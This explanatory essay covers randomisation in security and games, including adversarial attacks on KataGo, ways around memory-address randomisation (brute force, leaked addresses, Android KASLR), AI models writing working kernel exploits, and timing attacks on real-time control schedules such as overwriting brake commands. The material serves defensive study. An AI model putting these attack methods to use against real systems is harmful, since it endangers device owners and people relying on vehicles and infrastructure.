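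Steinhardt (2014), in *The Power of Noise*, mostly sided with Aaronson. He noted that the opponent need not be especially intelligent, since someone who keeps losing at rock-paper-scissors to a slightly better player can stop losing, on average, by choosing at random. He also argued that engineers should avoid software that works well only if its inputs follow a certain pattern, because every program that uses it then has to guarantee the pattern. For example, quicksort, a common sorting method, picks one item from a list, separates the smaller items from the larger ones and repeats this on each part. If it always picks the first item, it needs 499,500 comparisons for a list of 1,000 items that is already in order. If it picks at random, it needs about 11,000 on average for any list of 1,000 distinct items. Lists that are already in order are common, so the fixed version can be slow even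 without an opponent.

A programmer could fix that problem by picking the middle item, following Yudkowsky's principle, but other lists would then be slow. Attackers look for such inputs. In 2011 Alexander Klink and Julian Wälde showed that they could tie up web servers by sending data chosen to make a common storage method, the hash table, as slow as possible. Several programming languages responded by adding a secret random value to the calculation that decides where each item goes, which requires almost no extra computation. For software that accepts data from strangers, it matters little whether a slow input is accidental or hostile.

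In *Why Be Random?* (2019), the philosopher Thomas Icard found two reasons to randomise that don't depend on an adversary. One is that people sometimes run out of time to think, and the best option they have found so far may involve chance. A goalkeeper who can't work out which way a striker will shoot can at least dive left or right at random and be correct half the time.

Icard's other reason for choosing at random is limited memory. Suppose a machine watches the tosses of a coin that is equally likely to land heads 99% or 90% of the time. The machine can remember only its current guess about which it is. The best deterministic machine guesses 99% until it sees a tail, then guesses 90% from then on. It is right about 68% of the time after 100 tosses, but after 500 it has almost certainly seen a tail from either coin and does barely better than chance. A better machine returns to guessing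 99% with a probability of about 0.03 whenever it sees a head. It is right about 77% of the time, however long it runs. A deterministic machine would need more memory to match this.

Icard's example shows that randomness can help a machine with fixed memory even without an adversary, but it doesn't show that randomness makes anything harder to attack. He set aside opponents who learn a player's strategy before choosing their own, because the case for randomising against them is obvious. All four writers would accept the guard's 0.6. They disagree about how often an engineer who doesn't know where the inputs come from should prepare as if someone chose them to cause trouble.

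### Patrols at Los Angeles airport

A guard who tries to vary his rounds by instinct may not be random enough, which is one reason to have a computer choose them. Icard describes experiments in which people asked to produce random sequences included too few long runs of the same choice. People did much better when playing against someone for money, but some of their opponents still found patterns to exploit.

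The police at Los Angeles International Airport began randomizing their vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols in 2007. They could not check every road into the airport or keep a dog team in every terminal, so researchers at the University of Southern California built a scheduling program called ARMOR, which does a larger version of the two-gate calculation. Police officers estimated how much harm an attack on each place would do, with and without a patrol there, and how much the attacker would gain. The program assumes that an attacker watches long enough to learn the probabilities and then chooses the best target, and it allows for several types of attacker with different aims. It computes the probabilities that give the police the best expected result, then uses them to draw a schedule at random.

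Officers could require or rule out a checkpoint at a particular time, and the program alerted them if their changes made the schedule much weaker. They could therefore control the patrols fairly closely without giving an observer a routine to exploit. This kind of contest is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other responds, as when a shop publishes its prices and a rival then sets its own.

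There is much less evidence about whether ARMOR prevented attacks. The developers calculated that its schedules would do better than spreading patrols evenly at random, but they used the same estimated costs and assumptions about attackers as the program. Police also found guns at ARMOR checkpoints, but without a comparable airport or a period when the old and new schedules were assigned at random, nobody can say how many they would have found under the old schedule.

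The absence of attacks would be weak evidence that the patrols work, because attacks are so rare. If attackers would strike an airport like this once in 20 years on average, it would have a 78% chance of going five years without an attack even if the patrols deterred nobody. The mathematics of ARMOR is sound, but its value to the airport depends on guesses about attackers that few events could test.

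### A poker strategy that anyone can study

Poker allows a much more exact test, because the rules fix the payoffs. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta published Cepheus, a program that plays a two-player version of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. If a poker player raised only with good cards, opponents would soon start folding whenever he raised. Cepheus therefore sometimes bets with bad cards and sometimes only calls with good ones. The probabilities depend on its cards and the betting so far.

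The researchers found these probabilities by having the program play against itself. After each pass through the game, it computed how much more it would have won by choosing each alternative action at each decision. This difference is the action's regret, and the program gave more probability to actions with more accumulated regret. The weighted-majority rule shifts its weights for a similar reason. In a two-player game where one side's winnings are the other's losses, if both players keep their average regret low, they will on average play close to the best mixed strategies. The computation ran for 68 days on 4,800 processors, using about 900 years of processor time.

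Bowling and colleagues then worked out the best possible reply to the finished strategy. An opponent who knew all its probabilities and made no mistakes would win on average 0.000986 big blinds per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets. If the big blind is $10, that is about a cent a hand. The opponent would have to play for more than a lifetime to be confident that the winnings weren't just luck. The researchers also published the strategy, so anyone can look up what Cepheus would do with a particular hand.

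Within the limits of its game, Cepheus is a good answer to Aguirre's question of whether a system can be both controllable and hard to exploit. Its owners know how often it will make each choice, and opponents who also know this gain almost nothing, as long as they can't see its cards or its next random choice. But Cepheus doesn't adapt to weak opponents, so a player who studied their habits could win more from them. The guarantee is also limited to two players at a game with known rules and payoffs, small enough for a computer to check every possible hand.

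### Beating a superhuman Go program

The board game Go is far too large for that kind of check. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Both players can see everything, so a perfect player wouldn't need to randomise and could publish his reply to every position without helping his opponent. The best Go programs are much stronger than any human player, but they are not perfect.

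KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a neural network that judges positions with a search through possible moves. It learned mainly by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a second program purely to beat KataGo, which they kept fixed. When the second program looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It won more than 97% of games against a superhuman version of KataGo, and training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

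The winning program was weak enough to lose to amateurs, but it beat KataGo by letting it build a ring of stones around a small group and then surrounding the ring from outside. KataGo kept rating the ring as safe until it was too late to save it.

Random moves would probably not have protected KataGo for long, because a program that misjudges the ring will still lose it if it picks at random among moves based on that misjudgment. The same attack worked against several other Go programs, and one of the researchers, a strong human player, learned to win with it unaided, even though he could not have foreseen every reply. The attackers needed accurate predictions of KataGo to find the mistake, but much less accurate ones to exploit it.

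*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already tried, was to start a small share of the program's practice games from positions containing such rings. The second was to alternate between training an attacker to beat KataGo and training KataGo to beat the attacker, for nine rounds. The third was to use a different type of neural network, in case the old type was causing the mistake. The researchers then trained new attackers against each defended program.

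The table gives the results when the defended program made 65,536 steps of search before each move. KataGo is already superhuman at about 64 steps. The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a 2024 account of the work by the research group FAR.AI.

| Defended program | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|
| KataGo of December 2023, with practice on rings | 27% |
| KataGo of May 2024, with more practice on rings | 56% |
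| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| A program with a different type of network | 78% |

The May 2024 version did worse than its predecessor because it faced a different attacker, so its 56% doesn't mean that the extra practice weakened it. The defences made attacks harder. One attacker, trained with under 5% of the computation used for the nine-round program, won 81% of games when the program made 512 steps of search per move, but only 4% when it made 4,096. Another attacker found a mistake unrelated to rings, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason.

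Defending against a fixed attack took little computation. KataGo learned never to lose to the original attacker, but the attacker needed only a little more training to beat it again with a slightly different ring. Tseng and colleagues note that human beginners can easily learn to avoid every version. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, which limited how many attacks the defenders could practise against.

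This evidence supports Yudkowsky's claim that poorly understood behaviour tends to lead to an exploit. KataGo had won a huge number of games, but nobody understood how it judged whether a ring was safe, and its average strength hid a mistake that any attacker could use. The calculation for Cepheus covered every possible opponent, whereas a test of a Go program covers only the opponents that someone has trained. Tseng and colleagues suggest, but did not test, training methods that aim for the kind of strategy Cepheus plays and defences that keep changing while an attacker is learning. Researchers have used such training methods on Stratego, a very large game.

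### What this means for autonomous weapons

Aguirre's commanders would be playing a game without agreed payoffs. Suppose the guard has misjudged the second gate, and the goods behind it are worth 6 instead of 2. If he still stands at the first gate with probability 0.6, a thief who knows the real value can expect to take 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 a night from the second. The guard would have lost only 3 a night by always standing at the second gate. A general who chose at random between defending a port and defending an airfield would need to know what each was worth to the enemy, and the enemy would have good reason to mislead him.

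War also differs from poker because both sides can lose, as they would in a nuclear exchange. Von Neumann's theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that anything bad for one side is equally good for the other. Each side may therefore want the other to predict some of its behaviour correctly, such as which military movements are exercises and what would make it open fire. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a country can also threaten an enemy by letting a crisis get partly out of control, so that nobody is sure what will happen. This unpredictability works as a threat only if it creates a real risk of the disaster that both sides want to avoid.

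A random draw can create that risk without anyone intending a threat. Suppose that a navy's unmanned boats vary their approach to a disputed coast at random, and that each approach has a one in a million chance of looking like an attack and leading to nuclear war. After 50 approaches, the total risk is about one in 20,000, which in Aguirre's example is enough to offset all the soldiers' lives that the machines might save. Minimising the average loss makes sense for theft or poker because the players can recover from a loss, but they might not recover from a nuclear war.

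A more cautious navy could let its boats choose patrol routes and departure times at random from a list officers had checked, but not randomize the decision to fire. This is close to Yudkowsky's exception for values that vary within a range the designers understand. Random routes and times would make the boats harder to ambush, but wouldn't remove a hidden mistake like KataGo's from their software. An enemy who captured a boat could look for such a mistake by testing the software repeatedly, as the Go researchers did.

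Checking the list would also become harder if the enemy's boats reacted at machine speed, as Aguirre feared. Officers might find each of 20 manoeuvres safe, but if the enemy also has 20, one exchange can go 400 ways, and ten exchanges in a row can go about 10²⁶ ways.

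## Randomised memory layouts and varied software

Random memory addresses, Yudkowsky's other example of useful randomness, give much weaker protection than random keys. An attacker must guess among far more addresses than the thief had gates, but far fewer than 2¹²⁸, and on many systems he can try again after a wrong guess.

### Why an attacker needs addresses

A computer's memory is a long row of numbered cells, and a cell's number is its address. Programmers write most operating systems and web browsers in C or C++, languages that don't check whether a program is writing to the right cells. Suppose a programmer sets aside 64 cells for a visitor's name and forgets to limit the name's length. An 80-character name will overwrite the next 16 cells, which may contain the address of the instructions the program should run next. If so, the visitor can choose the last few characters to make the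 program run instructions at a different address.

An attacker who can redirect a program has to know where to send it. Attackers used to include their own instructions in the text they typed. Operating systems then began to mark each area of memory as either writable or executable, but not both, so that the processor would not run instructions sent as input. Attackers responded by sending the program to instructions already in memory, often in the standard C library, which includes a function that runs any command. Every copy of a program had the same memory layout, so attackers could look up the function's address on their own machines and use it to attack other copies.

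Address space layout randomisation, or ASLR, removes this advantage. When a program starts, the operating system shifts each large area of its memory by a random distance. PaX, a set of security changes to Linux, introduced the method in 2000, and most major systems later adopted it. The program runs as before because the system adjusts its references, but an attacker who uses the old address will almost always crash it instead of taking control. The method is public and only the distances are secret, so ASLR has more in common with a key than with "security through obscurity", although *The Illusion of Randomness* (Binosi, Barzasi and colleagues, 2024) associates it with the latter.

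### How many guesses

If the distance has n random bits, there are N = 2ⁿ equally likely layouts. When the layout stays fixed, an attacker can work through them in order and never repeat a failed guess. The right one is equally likely to be anywhere in his list, so the expected number of guesses is

(1 + 2 + … + N)/N = (N + 1)/2.

If the system draws a new layout after each failure, the attacker can't rule out layouts he has already tried. With N possible layouts, each guess has a 1/N chance of success, so he needs N guesses on average. Redrawing therefore less than doubles his work. Yudkowsky found the same factor of two for his combination lock. With 16 bits, the average rises from about 32,768 guesses to 65,536. Adding ten random bits instead would multiply the average by 1,024.

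Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, showed that randomising 16 bits of a memory address gave little protection on the 32-bit computers of the time. PaX could not vary the last 12 bits, which give a position within a page, the 4,096-byte unit in which the system hands out memory. It also left the first four bits fixed to avoid breaking up the available space. The researchers attacked the web server Apache, to which they had added a flaw like one in an Oracle product. A wrong guess at the address closed the connection at once, while a right one caused a visible delay. In ten trials, the attack took between 29 and 810 seconds, averaging 216.

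A critic on Dailydave, a security mailing list, objected that the conditions were unrealistically favourable. The two machines were on a local network, where connecting was about a hundred times faster than over the internet, and Apache accepted 150 connections at once. Even a hundredfold slowdown, however, would have lengthened the attack from 216 seconds to only six hours. The critic's more serious objection was that, because of a peculiarity of Apache, the researchers did not have to guess another 24 random bits, used for a different memory area. Guessing both numbers together at the same speed would have taken about 115 years on average.

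### What 64-bit computers changed

Shacham and colleagues expected 64-bit computers to offer at least 40 random bits, which would rule out guessing over a network. But processors use only some of the 64 bits. Binosi and colleagues put the limit for ordinary programs at 35 bits on Intel-type processors and 33 on Apple's M1, and found that no system reached its limit. The table shows how long an attacker would need to try every layout at 300 guesses a second, the rate Binosi and colleagues considered realistic.

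| Random bits | Time to try every layout |
|---|---|
| 15 | 2 minutes |
| 20 | 1 hour |
| 25 | 31 hours |
| 30 | 41 days |
| 35 | 3.6 years |

The tests covered Windows 11, macOS Ventura and Ubuntu Linux. Linux did best, with close to 30 bits of randomness in some areas of memory. Windows and macOS moved some areas only when the computer restarted, and in those areas about 19 bits of the address changed on Windows and 16 on an M1 Mac. An attacker could try all 65,536 values of a 16-bit layout in less than four minutes. An attacker already running a program on the machine might not need to guess, because they could look up a shared library's position in their own program.

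Linux has also lost some protection by accident. A change in version 5.18, meant to improve performance, made the system handle memory in larger blocks, which greatly reduced the randomness of library positions. An object that must start at a multiple of 2 MB instead of 4 KB has 512 times fewer possible positions, a loss of nine bits of randomness. As with Debian's faulty keys, programs kept working, so users had no obvious reason to notice.

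### One leaked address

An attacker who learns a single address may not have to guess at all. Suppose a library's help function always begins 5,000 cells after the library's start, and its delete function 8,000 cells after. If an error message reveals that the help function is at address 905,000, the attacker can work out that the library starts at 900,000 and the delete function is at 908,000. The min-entropy of the library's position is then zero for the attacker, however many random bits were used to choose it.

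Shuffling smaller pieces independently would make a leak less useful, as *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) notes. But commercial systems still move large areas as single blocks, mainly because this is simpler and faster.

Sometimes an attacker doesn't need a leak. Google Project Zero's *Defeating KASLR by Doing Nothing at All* (2025) examined the kernel, the core of the operating system, on Android phones. Linux randomises the kernel's position too, using a method called KASLR. But the kernel can also reach all physical memory through a second range of addresses, and on 64-bit Arm processors this range always starts at the same place. Linux's developers wanted to leave room for memory that might be added while the machine was running, and decided that preserving the randomness as well was not worth the work. Google's Pixel phones also load the kernel at the same physical position every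 time they start. An attacker can therefore calculate where any of the kernel's data will be.

Project Zero reported both problems, and the Linux and Pixel teams replied that both were intended behaviour. The researcher concluded that nobody should trust KASLR to stop an attacker who can already run a program on the device, but that it still matters against remote attackers.

### Crashes as extra guesses

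Shacham and colleagues could keep guessing the server's memory layout because Apache started a new copy whenever one crashed. Every copy inherited the parent process's layout, so each crash ruled out one possibility. Automatic restarts keep a website available after an accidental fault, but they also give an attacker more guesses.

A fault in the Apache web server supports Yudkowsky's claim that behaviour nobody understands is probably a step towards an exploit. For several days, Apache's own developers believed that on 32-bit machines the fault could do no more than crash copies of the server. They revised their analysis after someone published a working attack.

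PaX's developers suggested adding a program that watches for crashes and reacts to them. Shacham and colleagues objected that if the program shut the server down, an attacker could take a website offline whenever he liked. They cited an estimate from 2000 that Amazon lost about $180,000 for each hour offline. If the program reacted only after ten crashes in a minute, the attacker could make nine guesses a minute indefinitely. At that rate, he would take two and a half days on average to guess a fixed 16-bit layout, but about 113 years to guess a 30-bit one. Limiting crashes is therefore much more useful on a system with many random bits.

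### Varying the code

Yudkowsky observed that designers randomise addresses without randomising the code, but some researchers have randomised the code too. In instruction-set randomisation, the system scrambles a program's instructions with a secret random key when it loads them, and unscrambles each one just before running it. An attacker who inserts his own instructions doesn't know the key, so unscrambling turns them into nonsense and the program will probably crash.

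A compiler, the tool that translates source code into machine instructions, can make every copy of a program different. For example, it can put the functions in a random order or leave random gaps between pieces of data. Shacham and colleagues estimated that reordering the functions in a library would add 10 to 12 bits of randomness.

*Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses* (Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight, 2011) describes what these methods have in common. The defender uses a secret key to vary a service. The varied service must respond to every legitimate input in essentially the same way as the original, but the defender wants it to respond harmlessly to attacks that would have given the attacker control of the original. Both are possible because the rules of C don't specify what happens when a program writes outside the memory set aside for it. A compiler can therefore change the consequences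 of such a write without changing anything that a correct program relies on.

Yudkowsky's claim is therefore too narrow if it means that code must stay fixed, but his reason still applies. Engineers can vary code safely when they understand which behaviour the variation preserves. Evans and colleagues warn that varying what a program does at a higher level usually takes manual work, and makes its security much harder to reason about.

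Varying the code hasn't given lasting protection against every attack either. Instruction-set randomisation doesn't stop attackers who reuse the program's own instructions, because the system unscrambles those for them. Copies that differ are also harder to debug, interfere with security tools that look for unexpected file changes, and complicate reproducible builds, which let outsiders check a program by compiling it themselves.

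### Changing the system while it runs

A moving target defence keeps changing its secrets while the system runs, so whatever an attacker learns goes out of date. Evans and colleagues analysed how much protection this would add against five kinds of attack.

| What the attacker does | What repeated changes add |
|---|---|
| Exploits something that the defence doesn't vary | Nothing |
| Gets the program to apply the secret transformation to his own data | Nothing |
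| Guesses the whole secret, or finds a way to make many guesses work | At most double the expected time |
| Gets the program to reveal the secret, then uses it | Possibly a lot, if the secret changes between these steps |
| Works out the secret piece by piece | Possibly a lot |

The piecewise attack shows when redrawing does much more than double the work. Suppose the key is four bytes long and the attacker can tell when he has found each byte. He needs at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries, and about 514 on average, although there are 4.3 billion possible keys. If the defender replaces the key after every m tries, the attacker has to find all four bytes within m tries. Each way of placing his four successes among those tries corresponds to one possible key, so for m up to 256 his chance is

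m(m − 1)(m − 2)(m − 3) / (24 × 256⁴).

With a new key after every 100 tries, the attacker succeeds in about one round in 1,095 and needs some 110,000 tries on average. At 300 tries a second, that takes only six minutes. Evans and colleagues considered changing keys at this rate ineffective, but they reported that scrambling keys could be changed ten times a second with an average slowdown of 14%. The attacker would then have 30 tries with each key and would need more than four hours on average, compared with less than two seconds if the key never changed.

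Frequent changes can also help an attacker. Anderson and Mitchell found in *Parameterizing Moving Target Defenses* that some settings in their mathematical model made the protected system less secure. A message published by Openwall (2025), which hosts security mailing lists, describes a researcher who needed the kernel's working memory to be in a particular position. The kernel chose a new position at random for each request, but he could check it before attacking, so he repeated a request until the position was suitable. If one position in 32 had been suitable, he would have needed about 32 attempts on average, whereas a fixed position would have had a 31 in 32 chance of stopping him permanently.

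Evans and colleagues also describe a varied system that needs no secret. It runs two copies of a server, one using only the lower half of memory addresses and the other only the upper half, and sends every request to both. Any address that an attacker supplies will be invalid in one copy, and a monitor treats the resulting difference in behaviour as a sign of attack. Even an attacker who knows both layouts needs an attack that doesn't depend on these addresses. But the system has to do all its work twice, and the copies must behave identically on ordinary requests, so engineers have to remove other sources of chance, such as the varying order in which parallel tasks finish.

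### Removing or catching the error

Random layouts do not fix the programmer's mistake. Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Swift prevent most mistakes of this kind through rules the compiler enforces and checks made while the program runs. The 80-character name would cause an error instead of overwriting the neighbouring cells. This protection is deterministic, and an attacker gains nothing by knowing exactly how it works. *Reasoning about Probabilistic Defense Mechanisms against Remote Attacks* (2017) cites work by Pucella and colleagues that treats random variation as a probabilistic version of such checks.

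Apple introduced Swift in 2014, and Android's developers have used Rust since 2021, according to Consumer Reports' *Apple's New iPhone Memory Protections Safeguard Devices Against Sophisticated Attacks*. But much older code remains, and even new programs sometimes need to bypass these languages' checks to work directly with hardware. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe an error of this sort in software that runs virtual machines. Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model made by their company, Anthropic, found the error in a part of the program that bypassed the language's protections, but could not turn it into a working attack.

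Memory tagging catches many errors in existing code. The processor attaches a small number, or tag, to each block of memory, and the program's reference to that block carries the same tag. If the tags don't match, the processor refuses access. A common design uses four-bit tags, which have 16 possible values. If the tags are random and secret, an attacker who uses the wrong reference has roughly a 1 in 16 chance of a match. This is weak protection against a single guess, but a wrong guess can stop the program and leave a record. An attack that needs three independent matches would succeed only about once in 4,096 attempts.

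Some of the protection doesn't depend on chance. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes the system in the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air. The system gives neighbouring blocks different tags, so a name that spills into the next block always fails the check. It also changes a block's tag when the program reuses the memory, which catches references left over from the previous use. Kovacs (2025) reported in *Apple Unveils iPhone Memory Protections to Combat Sophisticated Attacks* that the system covers the kernel and more than 70 other processes.

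The tags still have to stay secret. Researchers had shown that attackers could learn them on Google's Pixel phones through side effects of the processor running instructions in advance. Apple designed its processor so that tags don't affect this advance execution, and it frequently reseeds the generator that chooses them.

Apple's attack team worked on the system from 2020 to 2025. It tried to adapt real spyware attacks to the system but could not get any of them to work again, even by substituting new flaws. Apple ran these tests itself, so they are weaker evidence than independent attacks would be. Apple acknowledges that errors within a single block can go undetected, since the whole block has one tag.

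### AI systems that exploit flaws

Some defences work mainly by making attacks tedious. Carlini and colleagues expect these defences to become considerably weaker against attackers who use AI models, because a model can do tedious work quickly. They think "hard barriers" will remain useful, and name KASLR as an example. Their results suggest that KASLR is a hard barrier only while an attacker has no way to learn an address.

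Mythos Preview produced nearly a dozen working attacks on the Linux kernel for someone who could already run programs on the machine. It combined two, three or sometimes four flaws, for example using one to find where the kernel was in memory and others to change the kernel's data. It also found a place where the kernel reveals one of its own addresses by design. The model found flaws in Linux that a remote attacker could trigger, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to Linux's several layers of defence. They tested one model in early 2026, and later models may do better.

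FreeBSD, another operating system, does not randomise its kernel's position. The model found a 17-year-old flaw in it and wrote a working remote attack without human help after the first request. One step seemed to require a search through 2³² possibilities, but the model found that the server would give most of the missing information to anyone who asked. Another standard protection also did not cover the FreeBSD flaw, so the comparison with Linux isn't a controlled test of randomisation.

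AI doesn't reduce the number of guesses needed to find a random number, so a limit on crashes delays a model as much as a person. But a model can look for a second flaw that reveals the layout, which has been slow and expensive work. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview wrote attacks in hours that professional testers said would have taken them weeks. In one test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's previous model produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

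Outsiders could not check most of Anthropic's findings at publication because more than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired and therefore secret. However, Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of the published examples with smaller, cheaper public models. Attackers may therefore not need the most powerful model.

Defenders can use the same models to find errors first. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, the system that Yudkowsky had praised for taking crashes seriously. The runs cost under $20,000 in total and found several dozen problems, including a 27-year-old flaw that let a remote attacker crash the machine. Once developers repair such a flaw, an attacker can't use it even if he knows every address.

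## Predictable timing in control systems: a safety proof that attackers can use

An operating system can load a program at random memory addresses without changing what a correct program does. Randomising when a program runs is riskier in a car or an aircraft, because a correct brake command is useless if it arrives too late. Engineers therefore run control software on regular schedules and prove that every task meets its deadline. An intruder can use that regularity to time an attack.

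### Why control systems keep to a schedule

A control system repeatedly measures something, calculates a correction and sends it to a motor or a valve. Engineers choose the size of each correction on the assumption that the next will follow after a fixed interval, so irregular timing can make the machine unstable. Similarly, someone balancing a broomstick on one palm can keep it upright with small movements if they look at it ten times a second, but if some of the looks come late, the stick will already have tipped too far for those movements to correct.

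Regulators also ask for predictability. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's review standard for the control systems of NuScale's small reactor lists "predictability and repeatability" among its fundamental design principles. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, developers check the worst-case timing of their code.

In many control computers, several tasks share a single processor. Under fixed-priority scheduling, which is common, the processor always runs the highest-priority task that has work to do, interrupting a lower-priority task if necessary.

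### Proving that every deadline holds

Suppose a car's computer has three tasks. Braking needs 1 millisecond of processor time every 4 milliseconds, steering needs 2 every 6, and a program that logs the car's location needs 3 every 12. Braking has the highest priority and logging the lowest. Each task must finish before it is due to run again.

The engineer has to find each task's worst response, R, which is the longest possible time between the moment it becomes ready and the moment it finishes. For a task with running time C,

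R = C + Σ⌈R/Tⱼ⌉Cⱼ.

The sum covers all higher-priority tasks, each with a running time Cⱼ and period Tⱼ. The brackets mean rounding up, so ⌈R/Tⱼ⌉ is the largest number of times task j can delay this one. Since R appears on both sides, the engineer starts with R = C and repeats the calculation until R stops changing.

Nothing can delay braking, so its worst response is 1. Steering starts at 2, rises to 2 + 1 = 3 and stays there. Logging starts at 3 and takes longer to settle:

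- 3 + 1×1 + 1×2 = 6
- 3 + 2×1 + 1×2 = 7
- 3 + 2×1 + 2×2 = 9
- 3 + 3×1 + 2×2 = 10
- 3 + 3×1 + 2×2 = 10

The longest response times are therefore 1, 3 and 10 milliseconds, and the deadlines are 4, 6 and 12, so no task can be late. The proof assumes that the running times are true maximums, that no task waits for another to release a shared resource, and that switching between tasks takes no time.

This proof gives a worst case, like the limit on the room's temperature in the heater example, and doesn't depend on exactly what happens before it. The schedule is far more regular than the proof requires. If every task takes its full time, the same sequence repeats every 12 milliseconds.

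### What an intruder can work out

Suppose an intruder exploits a flaw in the logging task and takes control of it. He can't change the schedule and can act only when the logging task runs. He wants to replace a brake command after the braking task has written it to memory but before the computer sends it to the brakes. If he writes too early, the braking task will overwrite his command.

When every task takes its full time, the intruder's logging task runs in milliseconds 3, 5 and 9 of each cycle, counting from zero. He can write out the timeline in rows of four milliseconds. Braking has a period of four milliseconds, so it always starts in the same column. The logging task has run in columns 1 and 3, so braking must start in column 0 or 2. Eventually the steering task will finish a millisecond early and the logging task will run in column 2. That leaves only column 0, so he knows when the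 brakes will next get a command without having seen the braking task run.

Sain, Adhikary and colleagues (2024) describe this method in detail in *Enhancing Attack Resilience in Real-Time Systems through Variable Control Task Sampling Rates*, and note that an attacker can often learn the period by watching messages on the network. *A Reconnaissance Attack Mechanism for Fixed-Priority Real-Time Systems* (2017) reports an attack that recovered the exact schedule with a high success rate, on real hardware and in simulation.

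*On the Pitfalls and Vulnerabilities of Schedule Randomization against Schedule-Based Attacks* (Nasri, Chantem and colleagues, 2019) describes two demonstrations of what an intruder can do with knowledge of a system's timing. In one, a hijacked task on a remote-controlled rover replaced the driver's commands before they reached the wheels. In the other, spyware on a drone could read the drone's position but not its photographs. It checked the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data, just before and just after the camera task ran. Taking a high-resolution picture changes much of the cache, so the spyware could detect when the drone had taken one and record where it was.

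An observer outside the computer may also learn a good deal, for example from its power consumption. In *REORDER*, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2018) mathematically split the schedule of four tasks, which ran 50, 100, 125 and 200 times a second, into its frequencies, and all four rates stood out clearly.

### Shuffling within the spare time

In lecture slides, Mohan (2022) asked whether engineers defending a system can make its schedule less regular and still guarantee that tasks meet their deadlines. TaskShuffler, which he and others introduced in 2016, does this by sometimes letting a lower-priority task run before a higher-priority one.

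Each task has a budget, which is how long lower-priority tasks may run while it waits. Braking needs 1 millisecond of every 4, so its budget is 3. Steering's budget is only 1, even though its worst response is 3 and its deadline is 6, because braking can run late. A delayed braking run may then fall within steering's 6 milliseconds on top of the usual two. TaskShuffler therefore subtracts 2 milliseconds for steering itself and 3 for the three braking runs, which leaves 6 − 2 − 3 = 1. When a task's budget reaches zero, every lower-priority task has to wait until that task finishes.

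The table shows the fixed schedule and one order that TaskShuffler could produce, with B for braking, S for steering and L for logging.

| Millisecond | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed priorities | B | S | S | L | B | L | S | S | B | L | – | – |
| One shuffled order | L | S | S | B | L | L | B | S | B | S | – | – |

In the shuffled order, the first run of braking finishes exactly at its deadline. Braking changes position from row to row of the intruder's chart, so he can no longer find it by ruling out columns.

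REORDER applies the same idea to systems that always run the task with the nearest deadline. Their schedules are harder to shuffle because priorities change as deadlines approach. Chen and colleagues set each task's budget at its deadline minus its worst-case response time, so the time available for shuffling comes from the safety proof. They also let the processor sit idle at random moments, because otherwise the gaps between tasks would stay in nearly the same places. In the example with four frequencies, shuffling made two hard to identify but left the other two visible.

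Chen and colleagues built REORDER into Linux and ran it on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. In simulations, REORDER added the most randomness when tasks used less than about 70% of the processor's time. Busier systems had too little spare time to change the order of tasks much.

### How much the attacker still has to guess

Yoon, Bradford and colleagues (2019), in *TaskShuffler++*, found that TaskShuffler left some moments completely predictable. In one example, three tasks needed 2 milliseconds in every 5, 2 in every 7 and 3 in every 20, and TaskShuffler always ran the first task in milliseconds 5 and 6 of each cycle. It had calculated the budgets in advance, assuming the worst delays would happen every time, which ruled out many safe orders.

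TaskShuffler++ runs its checks while the system is running. Before it lets a lower-priority task go first, it checks whether any higher-priority task could then miss its deadline, given the remaining work and the worst-case work that could still arrive. In the same example, the first task's chance of running in those two milliseconds fell from 100% to about 33%. The full check is too slow for practical use, so Yoon and colleagues also developed a faster approximate version.

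They made a second change because picking each task with equal probability is predictable. A short task will probably finish early, leaving a long one almost certain to run later. TaskShuffler++ is therefore more likely to pick a task that has more work left relative to the time before its deadline. With one task that needed 1 millisecond in every 5 and another that needed 4 in every 7, this cut an attacker's best chance of a correct guess from 87% to 75%.

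Yoon and colleagues measured security by min-entropy, for the same reason as in the PIN example. They compared two moments in a shuffled schedule, both with a Shannon entropy of about 1.29 bits. The most likely task ran 65% of the time at one moment and 49% at the other, which gives min-entropies of 0.62 and 1.04 bits. They scored a whole schedule by its most predictable moment.

Their measure also shows that no shuffle can protect a busy task very well. In the example, steering must run for 2 of every 6 milliseconds. Even if a shuffle spread it perfectly evenly, an intruder who always guessed "steering" would be right a third of the time, so the min-entropy can't exceed log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The memory layouts that attackers could search in minutes had 16 bits or more.

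The experiments covered 6,000 simulated sets of 5 to 15 tasks. Under TaskShuffler, 1,354 sets had at least one moment when an attacker could be certain which task would run. The approximate version of TaskShuffler++ reduced this to 269 and the full version to none. On the busiest systems, where tasks used at least 90% of the processor's time, 92% of sets had such a moment under TaskShuffler and 29% under the approximate version. The full version switched between tasks 48% more often than TaskShuffler on average.

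### When shuffling helps the attacker

In the fixed schedule above, the braking task always starts as soon as it is ready, so the hijacked logging task can never change the speed readings before the braking task uses them. In the shuffled order, logging runs first at millisecond 0 and again at milliseconds 4 and 5, while braking is waiting, which makes this attack possible.

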